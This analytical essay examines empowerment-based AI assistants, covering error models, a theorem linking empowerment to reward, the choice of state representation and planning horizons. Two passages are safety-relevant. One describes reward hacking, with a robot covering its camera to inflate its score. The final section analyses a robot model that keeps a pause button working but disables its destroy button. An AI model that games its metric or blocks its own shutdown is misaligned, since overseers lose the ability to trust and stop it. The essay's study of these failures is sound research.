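β also has a meaning only within a particular theory of mistakes. The Boltzmann formula assumes that every extra option is another chance to go wrong, which may suit a panel of unlabelled buttons but not an alphabetical list of books. Heitzig and Potham also use a simpler model in other examples, in which the person acts at random with a fixed probability ε and otherwise does the best thing. If ε is 10%, the chance of success never falls below 90% however long the menu is, so power rises with every option and there is no best size. Both models describe a person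 who makes mistakes. A designer who wants the robot to limit its menus has to choose the first, or find evidence that it is right.

A designer could gather such evidence without learning anybody's values by telling volunteers which of 19 buttons to press and counting the errors. If the volunteers press the right one 53% of the time, then β = 3. Repeating the test with more or fewer buttons would show whether the formula has the right form. Because the designer assigned the goals, they can tell which presses are mistakes, but the test doesn't show whether people are as accurate when they pursue their own goals.

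### Telling a mistake from a wish

Modeling human error brings back part of the difficulty that empowerment was meant to avoid. Heitzig and Potham's robot needs a model of how a person would act for each goal they might have, which is also the core of goal inference. But the robot needs only to estimate how often people fail. It doesn't have to infer which goal explains an action, so it doesn't have to decide whether a detour to the left reveals a preference.

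But a designer who estimates that from people's ordinary behaviour has to decide which of their actions were failures, so the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann described returns. Suppose somebody takes each of the four doors a quarter of the time. They may want a different room each day and always get there, or they may want C every day and choose at random because they can't read the signs. Capacity and effective empowerment are 2 bits in both cases, but power is 2 bits in the first and −2 bits in the second.

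The two accounts also imply opposite actions. If the person's wishes vary, the robot should leave all four doors open. If the person chooses at random, β is 0, and shutting three of the doors raises the measure from −2 bits to 0. A robot that mistook varied wishes for random choice would therefore shut the person out of three of their four rooms, without forming any belief about what they wanted.

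## What must be assumed about goals for empowerment to serve them

A person can have a lot of influence over what happens and still not get what they want. Anyone arguing that empowerment helps people therefore has to link influence to reward. The main attempt to prove such a link is a theorem in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*.

### A floor under average reward

The theorem concerns a person whose reward function comes from some probability distribution. The distribution can represent a population with different wishes, or uncertainty about one individual. Let 𝓔 be effective empowerment (the information that the person's actual actions carry about later states, added up over time), and let J be the total reward they get on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the discount factor γ is close enough to 1, then

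$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}}\;\le\;\frac{\beta}{e}\,J$$

Here β is the rationality parameter of the Boltzmann formula and e is about 2.718. Information is measured in nats, and 1 nat is about 1.44 bits. With β = 5 and an effective empowerment of 1 nat, average reward must be at least e/5, or about 0.54.

This is only a minimum, and a robot can raise the minimum without raising the reward. A robot that guarantees at least 0.4 might deliver 0.5, while one that guarantees only 0.3 delivers 0.9. The minimum also falls as people get better at choosing. With β = 50, the same 1 nat gives a minimum of only 0.054, although a more accurate person should do better.

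The theorem doesn't specify how close to 1 γ has to be, but it excludes short horizons. Ellis and colleagues set γ to 0 when they relate their coding assistant to effective empowerment, so the theorem does not support their design.

### Three conditions

The first condition is that rewards are uniform in a particular sense. Each state gets a share of a fixed total, and every way of dividing up the total is equally likely. (The printed formula also subtracts a constant from each reward. With γ near 1 this would make total reward negative, although the proof needs values from 0 to 1, so the calculations here leave it out.)

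Under this condition, the largest of N shares is on average (1 + ½ + … + 1/N)/N, which is 0.52 for four states and 0.29 for ten. Someone always in the best of four states would therefore average 0.52, less than the 0.54 in the example above. If the theorem is right, a person with β = 5 in a world of four states can never have 1 nat of effective empowerment. So the inequality limits how empowered such a person can be, as well as guaranteeing them a reward.

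The person must also be Boltzmann-rational, and the values in their Boltzmann formula must account for what the robot does. The theorem therefore assumes that people understand the robot well enough to predict the consequences of their own actions.

Finally, every state must remain reachable. This excludes death and any other irreversible loss. Suppose a person chooses one of four rooms, and the door locks permanently behind them. Averaged over all possible wishes, they pick each room a quarter of the time, so their choice carries ln 4, or 1.39 nats, of information about where they will be from then on. With β = 5, the inequality would imply an average reward of at least 0.64. But nobody choosing among four rooms can average more than 0.52, so the inequality is false here.

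As printed, the condition is only that the person can reach every state from the starting state, which is true of the locking doors. But the proof also assumes that where the person ends up in the long run does not depend on where they are now. A simulated game that keeps restarting from random positions meets this requirement, but a human life does not, so the theorem does not cover the case that Salge and Polani put first, in which a robot protects people because the dead have no empowerment.

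### How the proof works

The proof starts by looking very far ahead. In a world where nothing is final, the direct effect of any one action wears off. Someone who walks to the kitchen today could be anywhere in a year's time. Yet the walk still helps to predict where they will be, because a person who likes the kitchen will probably keep going back. The action and the distant future are connected only through the person's reward function, R. It follows that an action can't carry more information about the distant future than it carries about R:

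$$I(\text{action};\,\text{distant future})\;\le\; I(\text{action};\,R)$$

The rest of the proof connects the right-hand side to reward. A Boltzmann-rational person who gains nothing by choosing one action over another picks at random, so their actions carry no information about what they want. If their actions do carry such information, the person must be choosing actions that bring more reward. The proof quantifies this by bounding the information about R by (βJ/e)², which gives the theorem.

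That bound does not hold in general. Suppose a person is equally likely to want room B or room C, the right door is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, and β = 1. They choose correctly 73% of the time, and their choice carries 0.11 nats of information about which room they want, but the formula's maximum is 0.07. For a single choice, a weaker bound holds whatever the distribution of wishes. The information is at most β times the reward the person gains over choosing at random, which gives a limit of 0.23 nats in this example. Because the example covers one decision and the theorem concerns the long-run limit, it shows a gap in the proof but does not refute the result.

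But the guarantee becomes very weak in the long-run limit. The total reward is fixed, so when people can always undo their actions, each step affects only a tiny part of it. For example, suppose a person can switch between two rooms at every step, with γ = 0.99 and β = 5. Even if all of their reward is in room B, choosing B for the next step gains them only about 0.01, and under the Boltzmann formula they choose it only 51% of the time. Their effective empowerment is about 0.005 nats, which guarantees an average reward of about 0.04, whereas moving between the rooms at random would give 0.5. Someone with β = 500 would choose B 99% of the time, but any given amount of empowerment would then guarantee a hundredth as much.

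### What the proof shares with goal inference

Goal inference depends on the same quantity, I(action; R), which measures how much a robot with a correct model of a person learns, on average, about that person's wishes by seeing what they do.

A robot that maximizes effective empowerment still doesn't infer goals. It keeps no list of them and never has to commit to one door. But the proof covers people only to the extent that an observer could learn what they want from their actions. If everyone has the same wish, their actions reveal nothing further about it, and the proof's argument gives no guarantee. Both methods also assume here that people act according to the Boltzmann formula. A person who systematically departs from it can mislead a robot that infers goals, and the theorem guarantees nothing for that person either.

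An outcome can also reveal a person's goal without achieving it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare two versions of an interface for someone with two possible goals. In one version, the person gets what they were trying for 90% of the time, and otherwise the attempt fails. In the other, the outcomes are swapped, so the person gets the one they didn't want 90% of the time, and otherwise the attempt fails. An observer learns 0.9 bits about the person's goal from the outcome in both versions, but in the swapped version the person never succeeds.

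The theorem avoids this problem because it assumes a Boltzmann-rational person who knows the wires are crossed and would give the opposite command. For a real user who hasn't worked out the wiring, the robot's help could fail completely despite a high score. So the assumption that people understand the robot matters at least as much as the assumption about their goals.

### Power as average reward

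A more direct approach is to define power as the reward a person could get, averaged over the things they might want. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, used such a definition to study whether AI systems would try to gain power for themselves:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

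𝒟 is a distribution over reward functions, and V*_R is the largest total discounted reward that anyone could collect from state s if R were their reward function. Turner and colleagues subtract R(s) because nobody can control the reward for the state they are already in. The fraction in front converts the total into a reward per step.

If every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, a person's power in simple layouts is the average value of the largest reward among the places where they can settle. Someone stuck in the corridor has a power of ½. Opening room B gives them two places to settle and raises their power to ⅔, and opening C as well raises it to ¾. Their empowerment in the same three situations is 0, 1 and 1.58 bits, so both measures rank the situations in the same order.

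The definition assumes that people act optimally. Turner and colleagues point out that this oddly implies you have the power to win the lottery, because some policy has you buy the winning ticket. They therefore also define a version that uses the best policy the agent knows about for each reward function. In their example, there are five places to end up, two of which each require one exact action out of an astronomical number. With the same random rewards, power is ½ for an agent that knows nothing and acts at random, ¾ for one that can find the three easy places, and ⅚ for one that can find all five. To use this version, an assistant would need a model of how the person would pursue each goal, much like the model in Heitzig and Potham's approach.

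The formula includes 𝒟, which makes the dependence on goals explicit. Turner and colleagues note that if 𝒟 puts all the reward on a dead end, the dead end has the highest possible power. To get a general result, they take an arbitrary distribution and consider every way of reassigning its rewards among the states. They prove that if one state offers at least a copy of another's useful options, at least as many reassignments give the first state more power than the second as give it less.

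Researchers who work on assistance have used the result. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) cites it as suggesting that most reward functions favour having more future choices. But this doesn't establish that most people do, because a reward function that favours a flooded cellar counts as much as one that favours a kitchen. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some reassignments of reward may be more likely than others in practice.

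The option with more power isn't always better for most reward functions either. Turner and colleagues describe a fork where one route leads to three final places and the other leads more directly to two of those three. With random rewards, the first route has a power of ¾ and the second ⅔, yet the second is better for two-thirds of reward functions, because the first is a detour to either of the shared places. An assistant that sent everyone down the first route would slow most people down slightly so that the rest could reach the place they wanted most.

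### Which priors make empowerment a good stand-in

When actions fully determine outcomes, channel capacity ranks situations correctly if the goal prior is symmetric, meaning that swapping any two rooms leaves it unchanged. The average value of the best available room then depends only on how many rooms are open, and it never falls as more open. The uniform prior in the theorem is symmetric, and so is the prior for a population in which each person wants exactly one room and every room is equally popular. People's wishes can be strong or mild, provided that no room is a favourite overall.

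Symmetry is not enough when chance affects outcomes. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state, eight actions led to five outcomes with random probabilities. Each outcome was equally likely to be the person's goal, and the person always took the action most likely to attain it. The states in each environment were ranked by capacity and by a score that rises with the average chance of success. The two rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.58, which means they ordered about 79% of pairs the same way. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues regard this as a favourable test, since it contained no outcomes that nobody wanted.

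Song and colleagues build on the theorem and state its uniform-reward assumption. They drew the goals in their grid and Tower of Hanoi games at random, which fits the assumption. The correlation they found there between effective empowerment and reward is therefore no evidence about people who mostly want the same few things. They also report a correlation in web-browsing and tool-use environments, but it concerns how well AI agents perform tasks, not whether an assistant that raises a person's empowerment gets that person what they want.

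A skewed prior can make the most empowering action the worse one. Suppose there are seven rooms off a corridor. Of 100 people who come by, 58 want room C and 7 want each of the other six. The robot has time to open either C or three of the others. Each person tries the door they want and stays in the corridor if it is shut.

| The robot opens | Capacity | Effective empowerment | People who get in |
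| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C | 1 bit | 0.98 bits | 58 |
| three other rooms | 2 bits | 1.07 bits | 21 |

Opening the three unpopular rooms scores higher on both measures, even though effective empowerment uses accurate records of what all 100 people do. If all seven rooms were equally popular, opening three would be right because it would serve 43% of people instead of 14%. Choosing by capacity gives the better result as long as fewer than a third of people want C.

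*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* acknowledges this limitation in its appendix, which says the argument works for some other priors but in general needs a "correction term to incentivize states that are more likely" to carry reward. In the corridor, a bonus of 0.1 bits for opening C would be enough to reverse the ranking by effective empowerment, while reversing the ranking by capacity would take more than 1 bit. The theorem doesn't supply these numbers, and a designer can only set them by finding out what people tend to want.

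Turner and colleagues' definition needs no separate correction if 𝒟 describes the 100 people and assigns a reward of 1 to the room each of them wants. Opening C then gives a power of 0.58, and opening the other three gives 0.21. The designer could get this distribution from a survey, and the robot would not have to work out which room the next person wants. Its help would still be goal-agnostic, but it would depend on a goal prior that somebody had to measure or choose.

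## How the description of the world decides which options count

All the measures of control discussed so far depend on the *state representation*, the description that sorts situations into states. They treat two situations as different outcomes only if the robot's model puts them in different states. Choosing the representation therefore means deciding which differences count, just as a designer who asks people which room they want has already decided what counts as a separate room.

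### Ten lamps and four jobs

Suppose someone has four job offers and ten lamps at home, each lamp with its own switch. Their robot has time either to repair a wiring fault or to keep the offers open. If it neglects the wiring, the lamps will be stuck as they are, and if it neglects the offers, three of the four will lapse. A robot that maximizes channel capacity will repair the wiring, because the switches can produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 arrangements of light, or 10 bits of control, while the choice of job amounts to log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

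Most people would rather keep the choice of job. The robot would do what they want if its designer had described the lamps more coarsely:

| What the description records about the lamps | Control over lamps | Choice of job | The robot saves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| whether each lamp is on | 10 bits | 2 bits | the switches |
| how many lamps are on | 3.46 bits | 2 bits | the switches |
| whether there is enough light to read by | 1 bit | 2 bits | the job offers |
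| nothing | 0 bits | 2 bits | the job offers |

Describing the jobs in more detail doesn't have the same effect. If each job led to 1,000 distinguishable careers, the four offers would give 4,000 outcomes, or 11.97 bits. But the one job that never lapses would give 9.97 bits by itself, so losing the other three would still remove only 2 bits. Extra detail makes the loss larger only when some jobs lead to many more outcomes than others. If the job that never lapses led to a single outcome and each of the others led to 342, losing those three would remove slightly more than 10 bits, and the robot would save the offers.

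Heitzig and Potham's goal-based measure of power, which also counts options when success is certain, has the same problem. The designer also has to decide how to phrase the goals. Suppose each goal is a complete situation, made up of one job and one arrangement of all ten lamps. The person then loses 10 bits if the lamps freeze and 2 if the offers lapse. If the goals are single facts instead, such as "lamp 3 is on" or "works as a nurse", there are 24 of them. Freezing the lamps puts ten goals out of reach, a loss of 0.78 bits, and letting the offers lapse puts three out of reach, a loss of 0.19. The robot repairs the wiring in both cases, but the size of the loss matters if it is also deciding whether to help somebody else.

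### Renaming states and merging them

Renaming states has no effect on mutual information, as the kitchen and the cellar showed, but merging them can. Let A be the person's actions, S the resulting state and *f* a rule that assigns each state to a coarser one, for example by replacing the settings of ten lamps with the number that are on. Then

$$I(A;S)=I(A;f(S))+I(A;S\mid f(S))$$

The last term is the information that the person's actions carry about whatever the coarser description leaves out. It is never negative, so merging states cannot increase the mutual information. This holds for every way of choosing the actions, so merging cannot increase the capacity either.

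The last term is zero when the person's actions don't influence which of the merged states occurs. Ignoring a lamp that flickers at random regardless of what anyone does loses no information, but if the person controls the lamp, ignoring whether it is on removes one bit. Merging states therefore affects the score only when the person has some control over which one occurs, and in that case it amounts to judging that control worthless. Keeping the states separate is also a judgment, because it counts a bit of control over lamps as much as a bit of control over one's career. Renaming states has no effect, so without changing the formula, a designer can make the lamps count for less only by merging some of their states.

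Du and colleagues merged states by treating doors C and D as duplicates. That is reasonable if only the destination matters. But if C had steps and D had a ramp, a person in a wheelchair would not regard them as duplicates.

Merging also removes protection. If the description leaves out the lamps, a robot that could get the person a fifth job offer by cutting the power to all ten lamps would do so for a gain of log₂ 5 − log₂ 4 = 0.32 bits.

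### Traffic lights and religion

Philosophers of political freedom have argued about the same difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) distinguishes the negative view that freedom is the absence of obstacles, a matter of "how many doors are open", from the positive view that it is more about controlling one's own life, including one's own desires. Charles Taylor, who defended a positive view, criticized counting open doors in *What's Wrong with Negative Liberty* (1979) by comparing Britain with communist Albania.

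Taylor concluded that we can judge how free people are only in light of views about which purposes matter more. His example was Albania, which had abolished religion but whose capital probably had far fewer traffic lights per head than London. Only a minority of Londoners worshipped in public, mostly once a week, whereas traffic lights held up nearly everybody every day. If we judged freedom by the number of acts restricted, Albania would therefore be the freer country, which Taylor thought absurd.

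A defender of counting can reply that Taylor chose the wrong units, but choosing units that give the sensible answer seems to require already thinking that religion matters more than a short delay in traffic. If the description records whether a driver gets across town but ignores differences of a few minutes, traffic lights restrict almost nothing. If it also divides religious life into whether to pray today, what to wear and what to teach one's children, a ban removes thousands of options a year, and counting favours Britain. But driving can be divided just as finely, by treating each second at which a car might have crossed a junction as a separate option. Counting gives the sensible answer only if someone merges the arrival times and splits up the religious practices.

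Ian Carter, who measures freedom by physical changes, recalled in Costella's interview *Grounding Equal Freedom* (2021) that asking what it means to have more or less action available led him to "the problem of act-individuation", or deciding when we have one act and when we have two. Matthew Kramer, another defender of negative freedom, argued in *The Quality of Freedom* (2003) that measuring someone's overall freedom also requires considering how much their options matter. Their disagreement corresponds to a design choice for an assistant, which could divide the world by physical differences or let some differences count for more.

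Carter kept other values out because, as he told Costella, liberals generally treat freedom as an independent standard that they do not define through well-being or some other good. If freedom meant the same thing as well-being, nobody could ask whether a policy that made people better off had also made them less free. Similarly, an assistant whose description of the world comes from a theory of well-being would register a loss of control only where it was also a loss of well-being under that theory.

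### What the published systems count

In the grid test by Du and colleagues, only the assistant could move the blocks that trapped the person. To estimate the person's empowerment, they sampled 1,000 trajectories and took the logarithm of the number of distinct states in which "the blocks and the human" ended up. If only the person acts in these trajectories, the blocks stay put and counting them changes nothing. If the assistant acts too, two blocks that can each end up in three squares give nine outcomes, or 3.17 bits, even when the person never leaves the corner. A count of distinct outcomes does not record who caused them. (The assistant did free the simulated person in every trial.)

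Sampling causes a further distortion when the description is detailed. If 1,000 random trajectories each left the ten lamps in a random arrangement, they would produce about 638 of the 1,024 arrangements, giving an estimate of 9.3 bits. Adding the four jobs raises the number of possible outcomes to 4,096, but 1,000 trajectories would produce only about 887 of them, or 9.8 bits. The choice of job is worth 2 bits but would add only about half a bit to the estimate, because most of the sampled outcomes already differ in their lamp arrangements.

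For their moon lander game, Du and colleagues needed a faster calculation and replaced empowerment with a measure of spread. From each state, they simulated 10 random trajectories and computed the variance of the lander's final positions. Two things follow from using position alone. A lander that ends up upright and one that ends up tilted count as the same outcome if they are in the same place. And the score now depends on the units, because for any coordinate *x*,

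$$\operatorname{Var}(100x)=100^2\operatorname{Var}(x)=10{,}000\operatorname{Var}(x)$$

Measuring a coordinate in centimetres instead of metres multiplies its variance by 10,000. Suppose the final positions have a standard deviation of 3 metres sideways and 2 metres in height, and the bonus is the sum of the two variances, 9 + 4 = 13. If somebody records height in centimetres but leaves the sideways position in metres, the sum becomes 9 + 40,000, and the sideways position makes almost no difference to the score. Converting both coordinates multiplies the whole bonus by 10,000, which has the same effect as raising its weight from 0.001, the value that worked best in Du and colleagues' simulations, to 10, the highest they tried. Channel capacity would not change, since a new unit only renames the states.

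A designer can avoid this by rescaling every coordinate to have the same typical spread. But that gives all the coordinates equal importance, which is again a judgment about what matters.

Variance also increases with the distance between alternatives, whereas capacity increases with their number. If a person is equally likely to end up in either of two rooms 100 metres apart, the variance is 2,500 square metres. For ten equally likely rooms in a row, 3 metres apart, it is about 74 square metres. Capacity is higher for the ten rooms, at 3.32 bits, than for the two, at 1 bit.

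One of the conference reviewers of Du and colleagues' paper raised another problem. Crossing a road at a pedestrian crossing almost always gets you to the other side, while jaywalking can end in many ways. The reviewer asked what a wheelchair would do if it tried to empower its occupant by this measure. One can see the danger by splitting the variance of the outcome X into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(X)=\operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[X\mid A]\big)+\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(X\mid A)\big]$$

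Uncertainty about the outcome comes partly from the person's choice of action and partly from chance. Mutual information subtracts the uncertainty due to chance, but variance includes it, so a wheelchair that maximizes variance could steer its occupant into traffic. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the variance measure assumes noise is low and similar everywhere. When a reviewer asked them to explain how the choice of state space affects the results, they left a rigorous study of the measure's properties to future work.

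### Learning the description from what happens

ESR, the method from *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, doesn't need anyone to count states, because its neural networks learn their own representation of them. Nobody has to decide whether lamps matter, but whether the networks keep track of lamps doesn't depend on whether they matter to the person being helped. Networks of limited size have to discard some distinctions, and training favours keeping those that help match each recorded moment with what followed it. Lamps that stay unchanged for an hour are very useful for this matching, so training doesn't push the networks to ignore them.

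The records also contain only what people did. If somebody makes ten decisions about lamps every day and one about jobs every ten years, the networks train on 36,500 lamp decisions for each job decision, and they may learn very little about the decision that matters most.

The paper warns that an assistant able to restrict the information in its own observations could engage in reward hacking, scoring well without doing what its designers intended. Merging outcomes never raises mutual information, but hiding the current state can raise ESR, because ESR measures the information that an action carries about the future *given the current state*. Suppose it rains on half of all days and a person takes an umbrella exactly when it is raining. A robot that sees the rain in the morning can predict the umbrella perfectly, so the person's action adds no information about whether the streets will be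 wet later, and the score is zero. If the robot covers its camera in the morning and looks only at the streets later, whether the person took an umbrella perfectly predicts whether the streets are wet. The score is then 1 bit, and the person appears to control the weather.

### Where a better description could come from

A designer who doesn't want to judge what matters could record every difference in the robot's model. Heitzig and Potham's proposal to make every state a goal comes close to this. It requires no information about human values beyond whatever guided the people who built the sensors and the model, and it leaves the lamps with 10 bits. Their shortcut for calculating power under this proposal can inflate the count further, because it treats each route to the same state as a separate goal. Someone can turn on ten lamps one at a time in 3,628,800 orders, all of which end in the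 same lit room. Heitzig and Potham want red-teaming to examine the model's level of detail, among other things.

A second approach is to list only the kinds of outcome that people care about. This requires some information about values, but not much. With ten lamps and one choice of job, the designer has to answer 11 yes-or-no questions about which of them count, whereas ranking all 4,096 combinations would take more than 43,000 such answers. A short list is also easy to publish and criticize. But the same list applies to everybody. If it leaves out lamps, a deaf person whose lamps flash when the doorbell rings would lose all protection for them, unless the designer had thought of that case or the robot could learn about it from the person.

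Heitzig and Potham hope to derive the goals from large language models. This would draw on far more information about human values than a list of 11 answers, because the models learn from what enormous numbers of people have written. It would probably get this example right, since people write a great deal about changing careers and very little about the 1,024 ways to light a living room. But it would be hard to check which distinctions the model had kept, and how often people mention a distinction is an imperfect guide to its importance, since paint catalogues, for example, distinguish hundreds of shades of white.

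Describing a program only as text can make trivial choices count as much as important ones. Ellis and colleagues built a coding assistant that stops where the program becomes hard to predict. A choice between two equally likely variable names has 1 bit of uncertainty, the same as a choice between two equally likely algorithms. With a threshold of 1 bit, the assistant would stop at either, although most programmers care much more about the algorithm.

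Any description based on what people currently care about also faces an old objection to defining freedom by desire. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, if being free meant that nothing stopped you from doing what you want, you could become freer by wanting less, and a perfectly contented slave would be perfectly free. Defenders of negative freedom therefore usually refer to whatever a person *might* want. An assistant can make the same mistake through its state representation. Suppose employers have excluded a woman from three of the four professions for so long that she no longer thinks or talks about them. A description learned from her words and actions might merge all three into "some other job", and an assistant using it would treat keeping all three open to her as equivalent to keeping only one open.

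## How far ahead the assistant looks

The number of places a person can reach depends on how long they have to get there. An assistant that measures control therefore needs a horizon, which is how far ahead it counts consequences. The designer can set the horizon as a number of steps, beyond which nothing counts, or as a discount factor, which makes each step count a little less than the one before.

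### The middle of the room

Suppose a person stands on a 5-by-5 grid and can stay put or step to a neighbouring cell each turn. Nothing happens by chance, so their empowerment is the logarithm of the number of cells they can reach.

| Horizon | From the centre | From a corner | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 step | 5 cells, 2.32 bits | 3 cells, 1.58 bits | 0.74 bits |
| 2 steps | 13 cells, 3.70 bits | 6 cells, 2.58 bits | 1.12 bits |
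| 4 steps | 25 cells, 4.64 bits | 15 cells, 3.91 bits | 0.74 bits |
| 8 steps | 25 cells, 4.64 bits | 25 cells, 4.64 bits | 0 bits |

A robotic wheelchair with a horizon of two steps would gain more than one bit by moving its occupant from the corner to the centre, even if they had gone to the corner to read. With a horizon of eight steps it would gain nothing, so it would have no reason to move them.

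A long horizon seems better here, but it makes the assistant ignore delays that people mind. Suppose it takes one minute to reach a building's upper floor by lift and ten by ramp, and the lift breaks. With a five-minute horizon, repairing the lift lets someone on the ground floor reach a second floor, which is worth 1 bit. With a twenty-minute horizon, they can reach both floors anyway, so the repair is worth nothing.

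A short horizon causes the opposite error. For example, a second room of 25 cells might lie behind a door that takes the robot six turns to open, with the person at the centre of the first room and the door in the middle of one wall. With a horizon of six turns or fewer, opening the door adds no cells the person can reach. At seven turns it adds one cell, or 0.06 bits, and it doesn't add the whole room, or 1 bit, until the horizon reaches thirteen turns.

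A discount factor avoids these sudden changes. Heitzig and Potham's measure of power multiplies a person's capability to attain a goal by γ_h for each step the goal takes. If every cell is a goal and ζ = 2, the centre scores 0.05 bits higher than the corner when γ_h is 0.99 and 0.40 bits higher when it is 0.9. The robot always has some reason to save people time, but the designer decides how strong that reason is by choosing γ_h.

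Someone also has to specify how long a step lasts, because the discount factor alone doesn't determine how far ahead the assistant looks. At 0.99 per step, a consequence loses half its weight after about 69 steps, which is just over a minute if a step is a second and more than two months if it is a day.

### Short-sighted help in experiments

*Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (2021) tested an assistant that looked different numbers of steps ahead. The assistant helps another program, called the leader, which gets a reward for reaching an apple. In one layout, the assistant can use a switch to let the leader through a door. The researchers first trained the leader while the assistant acted at random. They then froze the leader's behaviour and trained the assistant to maximize the leader's future choice, looking 1, 3 or 12 steps ahead, with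 a discount factor of 0.1 or 0.7.

According to Cannell's summary, the assistant learned to open the door without any information about the leader's reward. When a high reward lay at the end of a tunnel, an assistant with a long enough horizon got out of the way, but one with a shorter horizon blocked the leader's path. This can happen because tunnels limit movement on the grid. In two steps, someone deep inside a tunnel one cell wide can reach only five cells, and someone at its dead end only three, compared with 13 in the middle of an open room. A short-sighted assistant therefore scores higher if it keeps the leader out of the tunnel. Over a longer horizon, the leader has time to walk back out, so entering the tunnel lowers the assistant's score little or not at all.

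A designer can make an assistant look further ahead either in how it measures the person's control or in how it plans. Suppose the assistant counts only the cells the person can reach in two steps but plans many turns ahead. Someone standing beside a heavy door can reach 13 cells in two steps if the door is open and 9 if it is shut. If the person is likely to walk past the door, the assistant has a reason to start opening it now.

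*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* criticizes earlier assistive methods because they measure empowerment over a single time step. Its own measure uses a randomly chosen later state, on average ten steps away when the discount factor is 0.9. The paper also varies how far ahead the assistant plans. An assistant that chooses the most empowering action at each step, with a planning discount of 0, "vastly underperforms" one with a discount of 0.9.

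This makes sense, since help that takes several moves may bring no gain until the last one. But the experiment compared only two values, and one of them made the assistant ignore the future completely. The result is a good reason to plan beyond the next step, but it doesn't show that 0.9 is better than 0.8 or 0.99. The paper's theorem about average reward doesn't settle the choice either.

### The person's patience and the robot's

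Heitzig and Potham discount people's goals by γ_h and people's future power by a separate factor, γ_r. Suppose a robot can rebuild somebody's front entrance so that their wheelchair fits through it easily. At the moment they can be at home or in the street, which gives them 1 bit of power. During the work they will be stuck at home for five days, with 0 bits. Afterwards they will be able to get to two more places, so they will have 2 bits for good. If ξ, η and ρ are all 1, Heitzig and Potham's robot tries to minimize the discounted sum of 2^(−power) over all future days:

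$$\text{leave the entrance:}\ \frac{0.5}{1-\gamma_r}\qquad \text{rebuild it:}\ \frac{(1-\gamma_r^5)+0.25\,\gamma_r^5}{1-\gamma_r}$$

Rebuilding gives the lower total when γ_r⁵ is more than two thirds, so γ_r must be above about 0.92. A robot with γ_r = 0.99 starts rebuilding the entrance, and one with γ_r = 0.9 never does. Changing γ_h would alter the number of bits, by making the two new places count for less if they were far away.

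The axioms require some impatience about both goals and future power. Heitzig and Potham keep the capability for any goal that the person has not yet attained below 1, because goals can become irrelevant over time. For future power, they adopt an axiom called impatience, under which moving power from a later moment to an earlier one always improves the result. This axiom requires γ_r to be below 1 but doesn't determine whether γ_r should be 0.9 or 0.999.

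### How often to ask "are you sure?"

In Heitzig and Potham's example of a person who gives the wrong order 10% of the time, the best number of confirmations depends on γ_h. Let *k* be the number of times the person must give the same order, counting the first, and let ε be the error rate. If the person contradicts themselves, the procedure starts again. Their capability to get what they want is

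$$C_k=\frac{\gamma_h^k(1-\epsilon)^k}{1-\gamma_h^k\big(1-(1-\epsilon)^k-\epsilon^k\big)}$$

With ε = 10%, this gives:

| γ_h | Obey at once | Ask once | Ask twice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | **0.810** | 0.768 | 0.662 |
| 0.99 | 0.891 | **0.964** | 0.958 |
| 0.999 | 0.899 | 0.985 | **0.995** |

The robot asks for confirmation once when γ_h is 0.99. The same formula implies that it obeys without asking when γ_h is 0.9, and that the switch happens at about 0.94. For large γ_h, Heitzig and Potham give the best number of confirmations, *k*, as approximately ln(1 − γ_h)/ln ε. If the error rate ε is 10%, each extra nine in γ_h, such as going from 0.99 to 0.999, adds about one confirmation.

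Heitzig and Potham set γ_r to 0 in this example, so the robot gives no weight to the person's power at later moments. It still asks for confirmation, because a wrong order lowers the person's chance of reaching their goal, and γ_h determines whether that outweighs the delay. If γ_r is above 0 and the order is irreversible, the robot has another reason to wait, since the person can still change their mind until it obeys. Heitzig and Potham say it will eventually obey, because otherwise the person could not reach the goal at all.

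The formula applies the same γ_h to all of a person's goals. Someone who tells a car to brake therefore has to confirm as often as someone who tells an agent to sell their house, if the error rate is the same for both commands and every question takes one step. A designer can avoid this by using a different γ_h for each kind of goal, but then has to decide which goals are urgent.

### Pausing the robot or destroying it

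Heitzig and Potham also ask whether the robot would let people switch it off. In their model, a person has more power when the robot is active. The robot can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. A working button slightly increases the person's power, because the person can choose whether to press it. The robot expects the person to press each button with some fixed probability per step. Heitzig and Potham find that, for most settings of the model, the robot enables the pause button and disables the destroy button.

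The difference arises because a pause takes away the robot's help only briefly, while destruction takes it away at every later step. γ_r determines how much those later steps count. Suppose the robot's help is worth 1 bit, the person presses each working button 1% of the time, and ξ, η and ρ are again 1. The table gives the discounted sum that the robot tries to minimize, scaled so that a step with the robot active and no working buttons adds 1.

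| Working buttons | γ_r = 0.9 | γ_r = 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 10.0 | 100 |
| pause | 5.0 | **50.5** |
| pause and destroy | **4.0** | 112 |

The robot lets people destroy it when γ_r = 0.9 but not when γ_r = 0.99, and the threshold is about 0.944. A robot that looks further ahead is therefore less likely to allow permanent shutdown, even though its own survival is not a goal in itself.

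These figures follow from Heitzig and Potham's definition of the objective, but their proof departs from it. Where the definition requires 2 raised to the power −ξηy for a person with *y* bits, the proof uses *y* raised to the power −ξη. The slip makes the robot look more tolerant of pauses than it is. In their numerical case the person has 100 bits with the robot's help and 90 without it, γ_r is 0.99, and the robot enables the pause button if the chance of a pause is below about 1 in 11 per step. With ξ = η = 1, the definition gives

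$$\gamma_r\,p\,(2^{d}-1)<1$$

where *p* is the chance of a pause and *d* is the number of bits the person loses without the robot. For a loss of 10 bits, the limit is about 1 in 1,000. So the claim that the robot usually permits a pause holds mainly for people who do not depend on it much. Someone who relies on it heavily, and who might have the most reason to want a working pause button, is less likely to get one.

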